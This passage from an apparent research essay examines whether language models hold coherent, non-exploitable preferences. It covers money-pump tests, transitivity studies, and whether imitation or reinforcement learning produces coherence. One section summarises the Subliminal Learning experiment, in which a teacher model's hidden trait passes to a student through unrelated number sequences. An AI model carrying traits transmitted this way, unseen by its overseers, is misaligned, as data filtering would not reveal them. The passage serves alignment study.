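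Models' answers matched their utilities less closely when the questions were open-ended. For example, the team asked which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum. Even the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time on such questions. A model may therefore rank outcomes consistently when it has to answer "A" or "B" but depart from that ranking when it writes freely.

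If a model always chooses the option listed first, asking in both orders makes it appear indifferent, because its answers cancel out. That is reasonable for measuring the model's preferences, but it hides a habit that a trader could exploit by always listing the proposed swap first.

*Utility Engineering* supports the claim that more capable language models state more coherent preferences, but it doesn't identify which part of training is responsible. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text explains why different models' utilities become more alike with scale. Language models first learn to predict text, which is a form of imitation, so the results fit the idea that imitating many people at scale can produce coherent preferences. But developers also trained models such as GPT-4o on human feedback, and the results on cycles compare models by MMLU score, not by training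 method.

The main challenge to these results is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which tests whether random variation around one ranking can explain a model's inconsistencies. It uses a property called strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if a model picks A over B and B over C more often than not, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. For example, a model that picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

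According to the paper, the models broke this rule more than any single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise could explain. After further controls, their preferences remained significantly intransitive for every combination of model and dataset, with p-values below 0.01. The models included OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, and the datasets included Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

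The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having a cycle in its most likely answers. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of conversations and C, A, B in the other 40%. It then always prefers A to B, and it prefers B to C and A to C 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to prefer A to C 100% of the time, but its most likely answers still form the ranking A, B, C.

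A trader could still make money from this model, even though it never contradicts itself within a single conversation. If the model picks a ranking separately for each swap, the trader would make about $58 on average by cycling it from A to C to B and back to A. The trader would make nothing from a model that always used the ranking A, B, C.

This matters for imitation because the student of the 80% cycle that picked a ranking at the start of each conversation had a low imitation loss. If language models do hold several rankings at once, imitation could preserve all of them and the conflicts they cause between conversations.

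### Tests that count the money

Economists' money-pump measures come closer to measuring exploitability than error-incoherence does. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example in which a shopper spends $11 on one basket when another would have cost $8 at the same prices. An arbitrageur could exploit the $3 difference if later purchases completed a cycle. The index averages such amounts over all cycles that violate consistency.

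Finding every cycle becomes impractical as the number of purchases grows. The number of possible cycles among n purchases is the sum of C(n, j) × (j − 1)! for every length j from 2 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j purchases. Ten purchases allow 1,112,073 cycles. An amplified system produces thousands of answers, so anyone applying the index to its output would have to estimate it from a sample.

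The arbitrage tests by Paleka and colleagues, described earlier, do count a trader's guaranteed profit, but they test beliefs about probabilities and not preferences.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tests whether models copy human preferences even when doing so leaves them worse off. Researchers told language models about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which people could exchange one for one. They also said that people treat the two differently, and gave examples in which people preferred a smaller amount of one to a larger amount of the other.

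The researchers then had each model choose between a lottery, with a 50% chance of 10 Tenits and a 50% chance of 10 Tanas, and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. A model that takes a certain 5 Tanas over the lottery gives up half the expected value. This is a dominated strategy, since the model could have played the lottery and exchanged any Tenits it won for the same number of Tanas. Comparing its choices for equal payments in the favoured currency and the other one shows how much it will give up for a preference it has only read about.

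This design separates copying from good results more clearly than most tests do. But the copied preference appears in the prompt, not in the training data. A version for iterated amplification would train a student on an overseer who favours one currency, then test whether the student also accepts the bad deals. The result would probably depend on whether the training data included such deals.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

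Comparing a language model trained only to predict text with the same model after reinforcement learning would help separate the effects of imitation from those of outcome-graded training. If the model had far fewer exploitable preferences after reinforcement learning, the reward would be a likely cause. If it had equally few before and after, prediction alone might be enough to explain this.

Experimental evidence is scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews tests of whether language models choose as a consistent shopper would, and finds that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It also covers newer training methods that relax the usual assumption of a single reward scale for everyone, but found no study that ran the standard consistency tests on models trained with these methods.

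Hägele and colleagues compare training stages only on accuracy. They tested Qwen3 models in a base version, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version that reasons before answering. Accuracy improved more steeply with size in the reasoning models, which they attribute to a combined effect of scale and reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy on science questions doesn't show whether the reasoning models would refuse to go around a preference cycle.

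The most relevant before-and-after comparison is in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, where reinforcement learning made a model's forecasts more consistent overall, but made the probabilities it gave to an event and its opposite less consistent with each other. We would expect this if rewarding accuracy removes some contradictions as a side effect and leaves others alone. One small model is weak evidence, though, and nobody has repeated the comparison with preferences.

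We therefore can't tell from existing preference tests how much of the coherence of today's chatbots, or of student models distilled from them, comes from imitation.

### What students pick up from their teachers

Experiments can test whether a model trained to imitate another picks up more than the answers in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that wasn't just numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned owls.

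The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher then takes one small training step, a small step of imitation on any of the teacher's outputs will move the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it.

In iterated amplification, each new model may well start from the same weights as the last one. A student might then acquire part of its teacher's cycle over trams, buses and a metro from answers about other subjects, so removing the contradictory verdicts from the training data wouldn't be enough to remove the cycle. But Cloud and colleagues tested single traits, such as a favourite animal, and a cycle needs at least three linked preferences. H's judgment also shapes the overseer's answers, so they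 don't come purely from a model with the student's starting weights.

Mazeika and colleagues ran an experiment that more closely resembles distillation from a group. They used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly whose members had profiles drawn from US census data. For each pair of outcomes, they recorded what share of the members chose each one. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose each outcome in the same proportions.

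On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it chose its own highest-utility option slightly less often (30.0%, down from 36.6%). The experiment supports the claim that a student can learn a group's preferences by imitation and apply them to new questions. But agreement with the majority doesn't measure coherence, since majority preferences can form a cycle.

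The 90.6% figure allows a rough estimate of how copying errors could affect coherence. If the student reversed each majority verdict with a probability of 9.4%, independently of the others, it would lose about 26% of the assembly's three-option cycles but turn about 8.5% of the consistent groups of three into cycles. If 1% of the assembly's groups of three were cyclic, about 9% of the student's would be.

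Real errors probably cluster on close votes, where a reversal is less likely to disturb the rest of the ranking, so the true increase could be much smaller. Mazeika and colleagues could measure it by counting cycles in the assembly's majority verdicts and in the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. That would also come close to the missing test of distillation, although their assembly had only simulated citizens, with no human overseer or earlier copies of the student.
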